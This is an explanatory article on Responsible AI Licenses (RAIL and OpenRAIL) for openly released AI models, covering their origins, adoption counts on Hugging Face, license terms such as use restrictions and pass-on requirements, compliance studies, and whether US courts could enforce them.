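# Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL and OpenRAIL): Use Restrictions on Openly Released AI Models

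## What are Responsible AI Licenses, and how did they spread?

A Responsible AI License, or RAIL, lets people use an AI model, dataset or program but prohibits certain uses, commonly including harassment, deliberate disinformation and breaking the law. Anyone who shares the material, modified or not, must impose the same prohibitions on recipients. An OpenRAIL is a RAIL that otherwise leaves people free to use, modify, share and sell the material. A volunteer group called the RAIL Initiative has promoted these licenses since 2019, but few developers used them until the summer of 2022, when the language model BLOOM and the image generator Stable Diffusion were released under OpenRAILs. By January 2024, about a quarter of the licensed models on Hugging Face, the largest website for sharing AI models, had a RAIL.

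### Licenses and model weights

Copyright law gives the author of a program the exclusive right to copy it, distribute it and make new works from it. A license is the owner's permission for someone else to do some of those things, generally with conditions. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (Contractor, McDuff and colleagues, 2022) lists four necessary parts: a licensor who holds the rights, a licensee who gets the permission, a description of the property, and the restrictions. Most programmers pick a standard license that other people already know instead of drafting their own.

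Standard software licenses are mostly either permissive or copyleft. A permissive license such as MIT or Apache 2.0 lets people do nearly anything with the program, including building it into a product they sell, if they keep the copyright notice and a copy of the license. A copyleft license such as the GNU General Public License (GPL) also requires anyone who distributes a modified version to offer it on the same terms. Muñoz Ferrandis (2023), in *Responsible AI Licenses*, sums up this bargain as "the community gives you, and you give back to the community". Neither kind restricts what people use the program for. The Open Source Definition, the accepted test of an open source license, forbids discrimination against any "field of endeavor", so weapons makers and hospitals have the same rights.

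AI models fit this scheme awkwardly. A model consists of code, which specifies a long series of calculations, and weights, the numbers that training adjusts until those calculations give useful output. The code is often short and already public. The weights are expensive to produce (training OpenAI's language model GPT-3 reportedly cost more than $10 million), and developers publish them when they release an "open-weight" model. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model privately, fine-tune it by training it further on new examples, and upload the result under a new name. The original developer doesn't see any of this and can't shut the model off.

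### Release without control, or no release

The same model design can find tumors in a mammogram, recognize faces, or pick out people from a drone, depending on the pictures it is trained on. Contractor and colleagues use this example to show that applications can be very different from anything a model's developers had in mind. One response from large companies was to restrict access to their models. OpenAI at first published only a much smaller version of its language model GPT-2, because it feared deceptive and abusive text at scale, and it offered GPT-3 only through its own servers, where it could cut off a customer.

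A university group or a lone programmer has no such servers, and no legal department to write a custom agreement. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) describes two options for them, which are to release without restrictions or not to release at all. The RAIL Initiative calls this a "moral dilemma" and says it can also harm science, because researchers who fear misuse may not share their work. Licenses with use restrictions were meant to provide a third option.

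McDuff and colleagues, including the Initiative's chair, Contractor, date the proposal of such licenses to 2018. The Initiative was founded in 2019, as both its own account, *From RAIL to Open RAIL*, and Contractor's *Responsible AI licenses* state. Its first licenses covered source code and end-user software, with no separate license for a model's weights. In 2020 it held a symposium on how to draft the licenses and get people to use them.

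### From ethical guidelines to license terms

Contractor and colleagues set out the theory in a paper they first posted in 2020 and presented in 2022 at FAccT, a computing conference on fairness and accountability. They started from the large number of existing ethical guidelines for AI. One survey had already collected 84 sets, most of them in favor of transparency and fairness, and all of them dependent on the goodwill of the companies that signed up. Legislation binds everyone but arrives late, whereas a license binds anyone who accepts it, and the owner of the licensed work can sue for breach of contract or infringement. They also expected many companies to police themselves, because corporate lawyers already read the license of any outside software before engineers may use it.

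To show that the conversion was practical, they rewrote principles from the Montreal Declaration, a Canadian statement on responsible AI, as license clauses. The principle that AI systems must not spread lies or propaganda became a promise by the licensee not to use the technology to spread them. The licensee also promises to put countermeasures in place, including human staff, if it discovers that the technology is spreading them by accident.

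Their other source of clauses was the factsheet, a document in which a developer records how a model was trained and where it fails. One weather model was trained on data from the northeastern United States and did badly elsewhere, so its clause forbade forecasts for any other region. An image-captioning model always gave an answer, even for objects missing from its training data, so its clause forbade using it to guide people with impaired vision. These clauses warn of a model's defects, whereas the Montreal ones express a view about right conduct. The general-purpose licenses that followed mostly contain clauses about conduct, probably because the drafters of a license for any model cannot know each model's faults.

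The paper acknowledges several difficulties. Earlier software licenses had also tried to restrict use. The license of JSON, a widely used data format, says the software "shall be used for Good, not Evil", and most users can persuade themselves that they comply. Version 3 of the GPL forbids added restrictions, so a RAIL cannot cover code that was received under it. An independent developer may also be unable to sue a large corporation for violating a RAIL.

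### BLOOM, Stable Diffusion and StarCoder

BLOOM, a language model covering 46 languages, was the first model to make the idea widely known. It came from BigScience, a one-year research project that Hugging Face led from 2021 with support from the French research bodies GENCI and CNRS. BigScience wanted anyone to be able to download BLOOM but worried that some people would misuse it, so it wrote a license with the RAIL Initiative and released the model under it on 12 July 2022. The restrictions apply to BLOOM's weights and to models derived from them, but not to the source code, which BigScience had obtained on ordinary open source terms.

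At about the same time, Meta released several models, including the language model OPT-175B, under licenses that also restricted use but allowed only research. Muñoz Ferrandis, who worked on licensing at Hugging Face, recalls that the resemblance made a naming scheme necessary. The RAIL Initiative published one in August 2022. Under this scheme, a RAIL must restrict certain uses and require at least the same restrictions on everything downstream. Letters in the license's name show what the restrictions cover, always in this order: D for data, A for an application or service, M for a model and S for source code. For instance, a RAIL-MS restricts both a model and its source code.

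The prefix "Open" means that the material is free of charge and that recipients may relicense it, or anything they make from it, on terms they choose, provided they keep the use restrictions. A research-only license cannot have the prefix. The Initiative's later online license generator labels that type ResearchRAIL.

BigScience's text then became the BigScience OpenRAIL-M, a general license for any model. At the same time, in August 2022, Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, which makes pictures from written descriptions, under an adaptation called the CreativeML OpenRAIL-M. Stable Diffusion went viral within weeks, which spread the license. BigCode, a successor to BigScience run by Hugging Face and the software company ServiceNow, revised the terms again for StarCoder, its 2023 model for writing computer code, and added a ban on generating malware.

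Adopters' own reasons for choosing these licenses are less well documented. McDuff and colleagues interviewed four researchers and developers who had released language, code, vision or robotics projects under such licenses in the previous two years. All four wanted to share their work but feared misuse. Their other reasons were practical. One said the existing open source licenses "didn't perfectly match our mission" and did not suit things like datasets. A roboticist needed terms about physical destruction, which other licenses lacked. Another had neither the expertise nor the money to write a license, and a fourth thought homemade changes to a known license would confuse people. The interviews lasted half an hour each and included only adopters, so they cannot show why most developers chose something else.

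### How many models carry these licenses

Uploaders to Hugging Face can label a model with its license, which lets researchers count licenses automatically. McDuff and colleagues found RAIL labels on 209 repositories in September 2022, 4,035 in January 2023 and 41,700 in January 2024. Their share of repositories with any license rose from 1% to 10% to 24.0%, making RAILs the second most common type after Apache. A separate count in Open Future's *The Growth of responsible AI licensing* (2023) put the share lower, at 0.5% in September 2022 and 7% in January 2023. RAILs ranked fourth by downloads, behind Apache, MIT and the Creative Commons licenses, so they were less common among the most used models.

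Much of the growth came from Stable Diffusion. Thousands of hobbyists fine-tuned it to draw in a particular style and uploaded the results, and its license obliged them to keep the restrictions. This made text-to-image models the most common type under these licenses. *An Empirical Analysis of Machine Learning Model and Dataset Documentation, Supply Chain* (Stalnaker, Wintersgill and colleagues, 2025) reports that in July 2024, 20,396 models had the label for Stable Diffusion's own license, CreativeML, and 30,095 had the general "openrail" label. CreativeML therefore accounted for 40% of the two combined. The true share of Stable Diffusion derivatives could be higher, since some of their makers will have picked the general label or "other", or lower, since anyone may attach the CreativeML license to an unrelated model. Either way, many of the 41,700 repositories have a license their makers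 inherited, and far fewer have one chosen in order to restrict use.

Two figures for 2025 measure different categories of license. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) reports that 12.1% of almost 650,000 licensed models carry a RAIL, counting any license with behavioral-use clauses, whether or not its name includes the word RAIL. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that 19.0% of 605,367 licensed models carry "ML licenses", a category that includes all licenses written specially for machine learning.

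| Date | Count by | Licenses counted | Models | Share of licensed models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | McDuff and colleagues | RAIL | 41,700 | 24.0% |
| January 2024 | McDuff and colleagues | RAIL and Llama 2 | 45,266 | 26.0% |
| July 2024 | Stalnaker and colleagues | All machine-learning licenses | 66,540 | 23.2% |
| April 2025 | Jewitt and colleagues | All machine-learning licenses | 114,797 | 19.0% |
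| 2025 | McDuff and colleagues | Any with behavioral-use clauses | about 78,000 | 12.1% |

The fairest comparisons are between rows with similar categories. The second row is comparable to the last because Meta's Llama 2 license also restricts uses, and between those rows the share falls by more than half. The two rows for all machine-learning licenses show a smaller drop, part of which may be an artifact, because Jewitt and colleagues classified 13.5% of licenses as "unknown" and some of those could be custom AI licenses. The size of the decline is therefore uncertain, but in both comparisons the share fell while the number of models rose by more than 70%. The "increasing adoption" that McDuff and colleagues described in 2025 is true of the number of models but not of their share.

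RedMonk's *License Distribution on Hugging Face* (2026) is the newest count. The software analyst firm scanned about 2.9 million models in May 2026 and found that OpenRAIL was the third most common license family, after Apache and MIT. Of the models with a license label, more than two thirds had a license approved by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the Open Source Definition. But almost 70% of all models had no license label, and every percentage above excludes them. Stalnaker and colleagues checked the 100 most downloaded models without a label and found that 16 did have license terms, usually on a linked page.

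### Developers who changed their terms

Some well-known developers have moved away from use restrictions. The Chinese company DeepSeek put behavioral-use clauses on its V3 model, then released its next major model, R1, under the MIT license. The Allen Institute for AI, a research nonprofit, first published Dolma, a large collection of training text, under its own license with use restrictions. It later switched Dolma to a permissive data license, which allowed it to release its OLMo models, trained on Dolma, under Apache 2.0.

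According to McDuff and colleagues, Stability AI moved Stable Diffusion from its original restrictions to an open source license and then back to a RAIL. The company has also moved from OpenRAILs, which must allow commercial use, to tighter terms. By July 2024, its fast image model SDXL Turbo had a noncommercial license. McDuff and colleagues read such reversals as a sign that developers are unsure what effect the clauses will have while there is no standard and no court has tested them. A wish for more users would explain DeepSeek's choice equally well.

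As of May 2025, about half of the leading open-weight model families had behavioral-use restrictions, either in the license itself or in a policy attached to it. These included Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma, Tencent's Hunyuan-Large, Falcon and Databricks' DBRX. Mistral, IBM's Granite, Alibaba's Qwen and Microsoft's Phi had open source licenses without such restrictions. Lists like this go out of date quickly, and licenses can differ between versions within a family. Qwen2-72B, for example, had a custom Alibaba license in mid-2024. In May 2026, RedMonk found that some Mistral and Kimi models had a "Modified MIT License", which it judged to be neither MIT nor open source because of the modifications.

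## What does an OpenRAIL license require, and do its terms survive reuse?

An OpenRAIL license requires anyone who shares the model or a derivative to pass on the use restrictions, including a company that only hosts it on its own servers. Most people who fine-tune a model and republish it keep its license label. Developers who build models into software rarely reproduce the terms, though many may not be required to.

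### Rights, derivatives and outputs

BigScience's license for BLOOM (2022) and CompVis' *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* (2022), the license for Stable Diffusion, have almost the same text. Both give anyone who obtains the model a free, worldwide, perpetual and "irrevocable" copyright license to copy, share and sublicense it, plus permission to use any of the contributors' patents that the model would otherwise infringe. The only termination clause ends the patent license of a recipient who sues someone on the ground that the model infringes a patent. No clause cancels the license of a user who breaks the use restrictions, so the consequences of a breach depend on general law.

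The restrictions cover the model and its derivatives. Derivatives include fine-tuned copies and some models that contain none of the original weights, such as those made by distillation, in which a developer trains one model to imitate another, or by training on synthetic data that the original model generated. The definition covers these models only if the training is meant to make them "perform similarly" to the original. Someone who trains a small image generator on a million Stable Diffusion pictures has made a derivative. Someone who uses the same pictures to train a detector of AI-made images probably hasn't, because a detector doesn't generate images. The law may not let a licensor restrict even the image generator. Berkus (2026), in *Output derivatives clause*, discussed a similar clause on an Open Source Initiative mailing list and thought it might prove impossible because of the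 limits of copyright in model output.

Licensors claim no rights in what users generate, so a user may sell generated pictures. SK Telecom's *CreativeML Open RAIL-M Guide* treats the user as the copyright owner, though the license includes no such promise. The use restrictions still apply to what the user does with the output, so posting a generated picture to harass a neighbor is a breach. But the requirement to pass on the restrictions covers only models, so someone who sells a picture need not attach them to it.

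Both licenses also reserve the licensor's right to restrict the model remotely, update it and alter its outputs. The licensor has little ability to do this once the weights are on someone else's computer. BigCode kept the right to restrict in its own license, but acknowledges that its model has no built-in mechanism for this and that a licensor can cut off only users who reach the model through a server. Both licenses also require users to make "reasonable efforts" to run the latest version. According to the RAIL Initiative, BigScience meant this for rare, serious failures, but some people read it as a duty to pay for every upgrade, even to a worse version. Later OpenRAILs dropped the requirement.

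### The forbidden uses

The two licenses share eleven prohibitions, and neither license mentions weapons or war. Some prohibitions depend on the user's purpose, such as the ban on spreading verifiably false information to harm others. Others depend on results, so a use that has the effect of discriminating on legally protected grounds is a breach even if nobody intended it. Two bar whole fields of use: medical advice and the interpretation of medical results, and information for use in courts, policing, immigration or asylum cases. The rest forbid breaking the law, exploiting minors, exposing personal information that could be used to harm someone, harassment and defamation, fully automated decisions that damage a person's legal rights, discrimination based on social behavior or personality, and manipulating vulnerable groups in harmful ways.

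BLOOM's license includes two restrictions that CompVis left out. It forbids impersonation and publishing generated text without disclosing that a machine wrote it. In *Community feedback on the BLOOM Responsible AI License*, a discussion that yjernite opened on Hugging Face, one user objected that the disclosure rule affected all of linguistic steganography, the study of hiding messages in ordinary-looking text. The RAIL Initiative's *BigScience Open RAIL-M License* suggests that users ask the licensor for an exception if they think a forbidden use is harmless in a particular case.

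### What BigCode changed

BigCode's 2023 license for StarCoder is the most thorough revision. The table compares BigCode's text with the BLOOM license.

| Subject | BLOOM license | BigCode OpenRAIL-M |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright license | Irrevocable, subject to the license's terms | Not described as irrevocable; obeying the use restrictions is an express condition |
| Models trained on outputs | Derivatives if meant to perform similarly | No such limit in the definition |
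| Restrictions to pass on | The same ones | The same ones, or similar ones that serve the same purpose |
| Newest version | Reasonable efforts to use it | No duty |
| Documentation | No duty | Keep it, and describe changes to the same standard or better |
| Medicine | No medical advice or interpretation of results | None intended to replace professional care |
| Courts, police, immigration, asylum | No generating information for these purposes | No fully automated decisions |
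| Discrimination | Forbidden if intended or if it results | Forbidden if intended |
| Malware | No specific clause | Forbidden |

BigCode allowed "similar" restrictions to accommodate companies whose standard contracts already contain equivalent terms in different words. Such a company can put the restrictions in its product documentation if its contract requires customers to follow that documentation. This makes the license easier to adopt, but it leaves each company to judge whether its wording serves the same purpose. The documentation requirement is meant to improve record-keeping as models change hands, and the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* suggests it could fit with rules such as the EU AI Act.

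BigCode's published list of changes includes the malware clause but omits the narrower wording on medicine, policing and discrimination, which probably matters to more users than the malware clause does. Taken literally, the BLOOM license would prohibit a hospital from using a model to interpret test results, even if doctors reviewed the model's output. BigCode's license would probably allow this.

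### Seven licenses compared

Other developers wrote their own lists of use restrictions. In a 2024 paper, McDuff and colleagues analyzed 77 clauses from seven licenses, including the BigScience and BigCode texts, Meta's Llama 2 license and one for a robotics platform called GRID. Two of them coded the clauses independently, and the team sorted them into 22 types. Almost all the licenses forbid discrimination, disinformation and breaking the law, and most protect privacy in some way.

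The licenses differ most on medicine and the military, which only some of them mention. Clauses on the same subject also vary in scope. One type of medical clause permits clinical use under professional oversight. Military clauses range from a ban on actively deploying weapons to a ban on any research related to military surveillance. On policing, one type of clause bans predicting who will commit a crime, while another bans only the real-time identification of people in public by their faces or other biometrics.

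McDuff and colleagues argue that such differences confuse users and weaken the licenses. A developer who combines models released under two such licenses will probably have to follow the stricter rule on every point, and must first work out whether differently worded clauses mean the same thing. However, a single fixed list of restrictions would not suit everyone, because a robot can injure people in ways that a language model cannot. As a compromise, they propose "standardized customization", in which developers choose from prewritten clauses.

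McDuff and colleagues built the menu as a website. A developer picks research-only, proprietary or open terms, selects what the license covers, and adds any of 15 optional clauses to 10 mandatory ones. Between March 2024 and May 2025, users generated 308 licenses, not counting obvious tests, and research-only was the most popular type. Some users may never have released anything under the licenses they generated. McDuff and colleagues see the results as converging on common sets of clauses, but the mandatory clauses appear in every license by design, and no optional clause appears in more than 25%. The mandatory set also differs from what the seven earlier licenses had in common. It includes a ban on weaponry and warfare, which only some of them had, while the ban on breaking the law is optional and only 23% of users chose it.

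The engineering association IEEE began work on a formal standard in 2019. IEEE's *Standard For Responsible AI Licensing* (2024), number 2840, applies to applications, models and source code. According to IEEE's summary, it specifies what kinds of clauses every compliant license must have and lets licensors add others. Licensors also define what counts as a derivative work, so two compliant licenses could presumably differ on whether a distilled model is one.

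### Why the terms conflict with the GPL

If a developer merges GPL code and OpenRAIL code into one program, no license for the result can satisfy both, because the GPL forbids added restrictions and an OpenRAIL requires them. Permissive licenses such as MIT let people add terms to what they build, so a permissively licensed component can go into an OpenRAIL project. But nobody can release a derivative of an OpenRAIL model under MIT alone.

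Separate licenses for code and weights avoid much of the difficulty. BigCode's *CodeML OpenRAIL-M 0.1*, an interim license before the StarCoder one, covered only the weights, and BigCode released the related source code under Apache 2.0. A GPL program that only loads such weights from a separate file is a less clear case than merged code, because the program and the weights may count as separate works.

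### From a hobbyist to an app

A hobbyist who fine-tunes Stable Diffusion on scans of old botanical prints creates a derivative model, which they may keep private. Uploading it to Hugging Face triggers the pass-on requirement. The hobbyist must then make the use restrictions an enforceable part of the new model's license, notify recipients of them, include a copy of the original license, mark the changed files and keep the existing copyright notices. The hobbyist can choose any other terms, such as a ban on commercial use.

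A company then builds the model into an app for designing wallpaper. This counts as distribution even if the model never leaves the company's servers, because the definition includes hosted services. So the company must put the restrictions in its terms of service and require its customers to obey them. The RAIL Initiative gives much the same answer for a company that fine-tunes a model for a commercial chatbot. The wallpaper company can still license its own code as it likes, or keep it secret. A customer can sell the wallpaper without attaching any notice, but may not use the app to make defamatory pictures.

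This chain can break at several points. The hobbyist may choose "MIT" from the menu on the upload page or leave the license field blank, so the company has no sign that restrictions exist. The RAIL Initiative advises a licensor who finds such a model to contact the uploader first, since the error may be an honest mistake, and then ask the platform to consider removing the model. The company may receive the right license but leave the restrictions out of its terms of service. Or a stranger may collect the wallpaper designs from the web and train a new image generator on them without seeing a license. Whether people further down a broken chain are legally bound is a separate question.

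### How often the terms disappear

The best evidence on the hobbyist's step comes from *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, in which Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) traced how 1.86 million models on Hugging Face derive from one another. They compared license labels across 320,065 links between a parent model and one made from it. The labels differed in 15% of cases, mostly changing from licenses such as Gemma's, Llama's and CreativeML to permissive and copyleft ones. Laufer and colleagues conclude that pressure toward openness outweighs the fear of legal action.

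The 15% is an average over all licenses, most of them permissive, so the rate for RAILs alone could be quite different. An OpenRAIL allows a new license that keeps the restrictions, so a changed label is not always a breach. An MIT label on a Stable Diffusion derivative is more likely to be one, because the MIT license has no use restrictions. Laufer and colleagues also found that a derivative's description page is about half as long as its parent's, which suggests that few people would meet BigCode's documentation requirement.

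Jewitt and colleagues studied the company's step in their 2025 audit. They collected records of 1.6 million models, selected the 9,112 with more than 20 "likes", and searched the code-sharing site GitHub for Python files that named them. To exclude passing mentions, they parsed each file and checked it against 11,000 patterns of code that load or run a model. This left 136,375 repositories using 6,999 models. They then used a scanning program to identify the licenses in each repository and a table of rules to check whether those licenses were compatible with the model's license.

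By these rules, 35.5% of 362,424 links between a model and a repository were violations. In most of these violations (109,214), the model had a machine-learning license and the repository had a permissive one. The machine-learning category includes Llama's license as well as the RAILs. Only 0.4% of repositories that used a model under a machine-learning license also had a license of that type. Jewitt and colleagues describe this as systemic non-compliance.

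That conclusion is too strong. A repository's license normally covers the code in it, and a program can load Stable Diffusion with one line that fetches the weights from Hugging Face, where they remain under their own license. The CreativeML license requires people to pass on its terms when they share or host the model, and a programmer who publishes that line under MIT has done neither. Jewitt and colleagues themselves note that an application's own code may have a different license, so long as the application includes the model's terms.

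Their other figures support this. Permissive licenses made up 90.6% of all the licenses they found in repositories, and machine-learning licenses 0.2%. Programmers who never considered the model's license would produce about the same pattern. The violation rate also depends heavily on the compatibility rules used. It fell from 35.5% to 3.2% when they applied an EU compatibility table, which lacks rules for machine-learning licenses. Counting real breaches would require identifying the applications that contain or host the weights and then reading their terms of service. The 0.4% does show that developers hardly ever put a copy of the model's license in their repositories, because the scan covered notice files and could detect several licenses at once.

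*Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls the removal or replacement of obligations as material moves from dataset to model to application "license laundering". The study traced 232,270 chains of a dataset, a model and an application. In 62.3% of them, at least one of the three had no declared license. Among the chains with a known license at every stage, machine-learning licenses survived 4.2% of the steps from model to application, and 77.9% of those steps ended in a permissive license. The rise from 0.4% in the same group's study a year earlier is not evidence of improvement, because the new sample included only models that declare their training data, about 7% of those on Hugging Face.

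This study also compares license labels, so the objection about code and weights applies again. In its StarCoder example, 314 of the 321 applications with a known license did not carry StarCoder's type of license, and Jewitt and colleagues write that for these "no record of those prohibitions survives". But BigCode makes people accept the license before downloading StarCoder, so someone who installs one of these applications and fetches the weights from the official page will see the prohibitions there. Visitors to a website that runs StarCoder on its own servers will not see them unless the site's operator includes them in its terms.

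Developers neglect much lighter conditions too. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) examined models labeled with the permissive licenses MIT, Apache 2.0 and BSD, which require little more than including a copy of the license and the copyright notice. Of these models, 95.8% lacked the full license text. Even where the publisher had supplied both the text and the notice, only 5.75% of applications kept the notice.

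## Can the use restrictions be enforced?

The use restrictions probably can't be enforced in US courts in most cases. To enforce one, a developer has to find out about the violation, have a legal claim against the person responsible, and be willing to go to court. All three are doubtful for open-weight models. Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had sued over responsible-use terms when they wrote their law review article *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2025), and there appear to have been no such suits since, as of December 2026. The restrictions have more influence on companies whose lawyers read licenses.

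### Finding out about a violation

When a political committee used OpenAI's model to build a chatbot imitating Dean Phillips, a 2024 presidential candidate, OpenAI banned the developer's account. The publisher of an open-weight model has no accounts to monitor or close. Some commercial licenses require annual audits or usage reports, but a licensor can't audit users it doesn't know about.

McDuff and colleagues argued in 2025 that developers urgently need tracking tools, and described several options. Fingerprinting identifies a model by its internal or outward characteristics, so it might reveal that an unlabeled upload is a copy of Stable Diffusion. A watermark is a hidden pattern in generated text or pictures that identifies the model that made them. The public could also report violations on a site like Open Source Stack Exchange, where programmers already discuss license problems.

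A fingerprint or watermark can show which model someone used, but most of the restrictions concern what the person did with the output and why. A fake news report written to deceive voters and one written for a novel could have the same watermark. People who run a model on their own computers can also change the software or the weights, which may let them remove the watermark. McDuff and colleagues acknowledge that good methods for tracing models and outputs don't yet exist, and say developers may instead try to make their models bad at forbidden tasks. Built-in safeguards have been fragile so far. Henderson and Lemley cite research in which deleting 3% of a model's weights removed its safety training.

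However, some violations are easy to find. Websites have used modified open models to make sexual images of real people without their consent, but the models' developers did not sue.

### Does anyone own the weights?

An ordinary open source license can be enforced because someone owns the copyright in the program. Copying it without permission is infringement, so a user who breaks the license's conditions loses permission and the owner can sue. A federal appeals court accepted this reasoning in Jacobsen v. Katzer (2008). If nobody owns a copyright in a model's weights, people don't need permission to copy them, and the licensor can't sue for infringement when someone breaks the use restrictions.

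Henderson and Lemley think US copyright probably does not protect model weights, for two reasons. First, it requires a human author. The Copyright Office generally refuses to register pictures made from a prompt alone, because it compares prompts to "instructions to a commissioned artist" and the machine determines how to carry them out. Similarly, a model's developer chooses the training data and method, but an automatic process sets each of the billions of weights. Second, copyright excludes procedures and methods of operation, and weights are in effect a procedure for turning input into output.

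Courts have since confirmed that copyright requires a human author. Penn Libraries describes an appeals court decision against Stephen Thaler, who sought copyright in a work and named an AI system, the "Creativity Machine", as its author. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026, according to the law firm Finnegan. This does not settle whether model weights can be copyrighted, because Thaler named no human author, whereas an AI company would name its engineers and point to the choices they made in training.

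One counterargument is that copyright protects object code, the ones and zeros that a processor executes and the form in which companies distribute most programs. Like weights, object code is functional and nearly unreadable, yet copying it wholesale is infringement, and people who download weights copy them wholesale too. Henderson and Lemley answer that object code still contains human expression because it is a translation of source code that a programmer wrote, whereas weights have no human-written original.

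A developer might look for that human contribution in the training data, since a creative selection of material can have its own copyright. Henderson and Lemley doubt this would work, because most developers gather and filter their data automatically. The argument is also awkward for AI companies if it implies that a model contains its training data, as copyright owners allege when they sue. *World Map Copyright Cases* (2026), from the litigation tracker ChatGPT Is Eating the World, lists two European rulings on that allegation. A Munich court found that OpenAI's models contained song lyrics, while the High Court in London found no evidence that Stability AI's model had stored copies of Getty's pictures. Neither ruling decided who owns the weights, and no other court appears to have done so.

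Copyright is more likely to protect the code that runs a model than the model's weights. But many programs can load the same weights, so a user can avoid the developer's code. Copyright in the code would also be little help to a licensor like BigScience, which did not apply the use restrictions to BLOOM's source code.

The answer could differ abroad. British law protects some computer-generated works that have no human author, treating whoever arranged their creation as the author, and this protection might cover weights. In March 2026 the UK government proposed removing it, though AIMultiple notes that it stays in force unless Parliament changes the law. The EU has a separate right in databases, but a developer would have to persuade a court that weights are a database. Henderson and Lemley cite scholars who see similar obstacles to copyright in weights under Canadian and EU law.

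### Infringement or breach of contract

Even if copyright protects a model's weights, breaking a license term is not always infringement. US courts distinguish conditions, which limit the permission to copy, from covenants, which are promises the user makes in return for that permission. Breaking a covenant breaches the contract but does not make the copying unauthorized. In MDY v. Blizzard (2010), a federal appeals court held that players who used forbidden bots in World of Warcraft had broken their contract without infringing copyright. Breaking a term can be infringement only if the term is connected to one of the copyright owner's exclusive rights, such as copying or distribution.

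The requirement to pass on the restrictions probably meets this test, because it governs distribution. A ban on harassment is harder to connect to copying, since a person can harass someone with a picture long after generating it. BigCode made obeying the restrictions an express condition of its license, which should help, but a court could still require a connection to copying.

Copyright binds everyone, including people who never saw the license, and an infringer may owe damages within a range set by statute. For breach of contract, a developer can sue only someone who agreed to the terms, and it usually has to prove how much money it lost, which may be none if it gave the model away.

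### Three problems with contract claims

The developer must first show that the user agreed to the restrictions. US courts generally enforce terms that a user accepts by clicking a button, but are much less willing to enforce terms that merely appear on a website. The official download pages for Llama and Stable Diffusion now require users to click to accept the terms, but people who get the same models from someone else's page may never see any terms.

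A valid contract may then run into copyright preemption, the doctrine under which federal copyright law displaces some state-law claims, including contract claims. It stops people from using state law to recreate rights that Congress chose not to grant, so it can apply even to material that has no copyright. Appeals courts disagree about how far it reaches:

- **ProCD v. Zeidenberg (1996).** A buyer of a telephone-directory database ignored a ban on commercial use. The Seventh Circuit enforced the ban, reasoning that a contract affects only the people who agree to it, whereas copyright affects everyone. Courts that follow this decision rarely find a contract preempted.
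- **ML Genius v. Google (2022).** Genius, a website where fans transcribe song lyrics, accused Google of copying its transcriptions in breach of its terms. Genius didn't own the lyrics. The Second Circuit threw out the claim because Genius was using a contract to control copying.
- **X Corp. v. Bright Data (2024).** X, formerly Twitter, sued a company that collected and sold public posts, which belong to X's users. Judge William Alsup, in a California trial court, asked whether the claims would obstruct the purposes of copyright law. He found that they would, because X was trying to set up "its own private copyright system" through standard terms imposed on hundreds of millions of people.

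Henderson and Lemley expect bans on competition to do worst under these decisions. Many AI companies forbid customers to train a rival model on model outputs, which closely resembles Genius trying to control lyrics it did not own. Responsible-use terms have better prospects because they aim to prevent harm to other people. For example, a ban on impersonation protects privacy, and a ban on malware protects public safety. A court could treat that purpose as the extra element that distinguishes the claim from a copyright claim. Judges may also see good policy reasons to enforce such terms. But if more courts adopt Alsup's approach, even these terms could fail, because the developer would still be imposing private rules on material that nobody owns.

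By this reasoning, a RAIL's pass-on requirement is a good candidate for a copyright condition, but as a contract term it is at high risk of preemption because it regulates copying. The use restrictions are less likely to count as copyright conditions but more likely to survive as contract terms. So if copyright does not protect model weights, a developer's best remaining claim is against a user who clicked "accept" and then used the model harmfully.

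The remaining difficulty is that a contract binds only the people who agree to it. Courts have sometimes let a term attached to a particular object or copy of a program bind later owners. Henderson and Lemley doubt that this would help with AI models, because there may be no property for the term to attach to. OpenRAILs try to avoid the problem by requiring anyone who passes on a model to bind the recipient to the use restrictions, but this fails as soon as someone leaves them out.

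### Intimate images from a re-uploaded model

Suppose someone fine-tunes Stable Diffusion to produce realistic nudes and posts the result publicly under the MIT license, which has no use restrictions. Another person downloads the model and makes sexual pictures of a former colleague. Stable Diffusion's license forbids harassment and was meant to prevent this kind of use. The table lists the possible lawsuits.

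| Who sues | Whom | Basis | Possible remedy | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensor of Stable Diffusion | The person who made the pictures | Copyright | Order to stop, damages | The weights may have no copyright |
| Licensor of Stable Diffusion | The person who made the pictures | Contract | Damages, perhaps an order to stop | This person never agreed to the license |
| Licensor of Stable Diffusion | The uploader | Contract or copyright, for dropping the restrictions | Order to remove or relabel the model, damages | Preemption, no copyright, or no provable loss |
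| The colleague | The person who made the pictures | Laws on privacy, defamation or intimate images | Damages, removal of the pictures | Identifying the person; laws differ by place |
| A public authority | A business that offers such pictures | Consumer protection or criminal law | Order to stop, penalties | Finding the owners |

If copyright protects the weights, the licensor's best argument is that the uploader had no right to offer the model under MIT terms, and that the person who downloaded it therefore copied it without valid permission. But the same argument would work against someone who used the model for a harmless purpose, so the case would be about the missing license terms rather than how the model was used.

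Anti-hacking law is unlikely to help either, even if the user switched off a safety filter. Under Van Buren v. United States (2021), a person does not violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act by misusing something they may lawfully access, and anyone who downloads the weights has access to the whole model. The colleague has the strongest reason to sue, but is not a party to the license and would normally have to rely on other laws.

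In August 2024, San Francisco's City Attorney sued the owners of websites that used modified open models to make intimate images without consent. The office relied on California's unfair competition law rather than the license, so the city does not have to show that anyone owns the weights or agreed to the model's terms. It asked for civil penalties and a court order to stop. It could also sue the businesses providing the service without having to find each user.

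### Who would go to court?

Henderson and Lemley think cost alone does not explain the lack of lawsuits, because some model developers are among the world's largest companies and lawyers might take the worst cases for free. This argument is weaker for university groups and for BigScience, which was a one-year project.

Large AI companies also have a reason not to sue. They train their models on material collected from the web, sometimes against the websites' wishes, and a ruling that online terms are enforceable would help those websites sue them. Google, for instance, had not sued the companies that reportedly scraped YouTube in breach of its terms. Henderson and Lemley have seen AI companies threaten to enforce their terms, and think companies will probably enforce bans on competition long before bans on harmful use.

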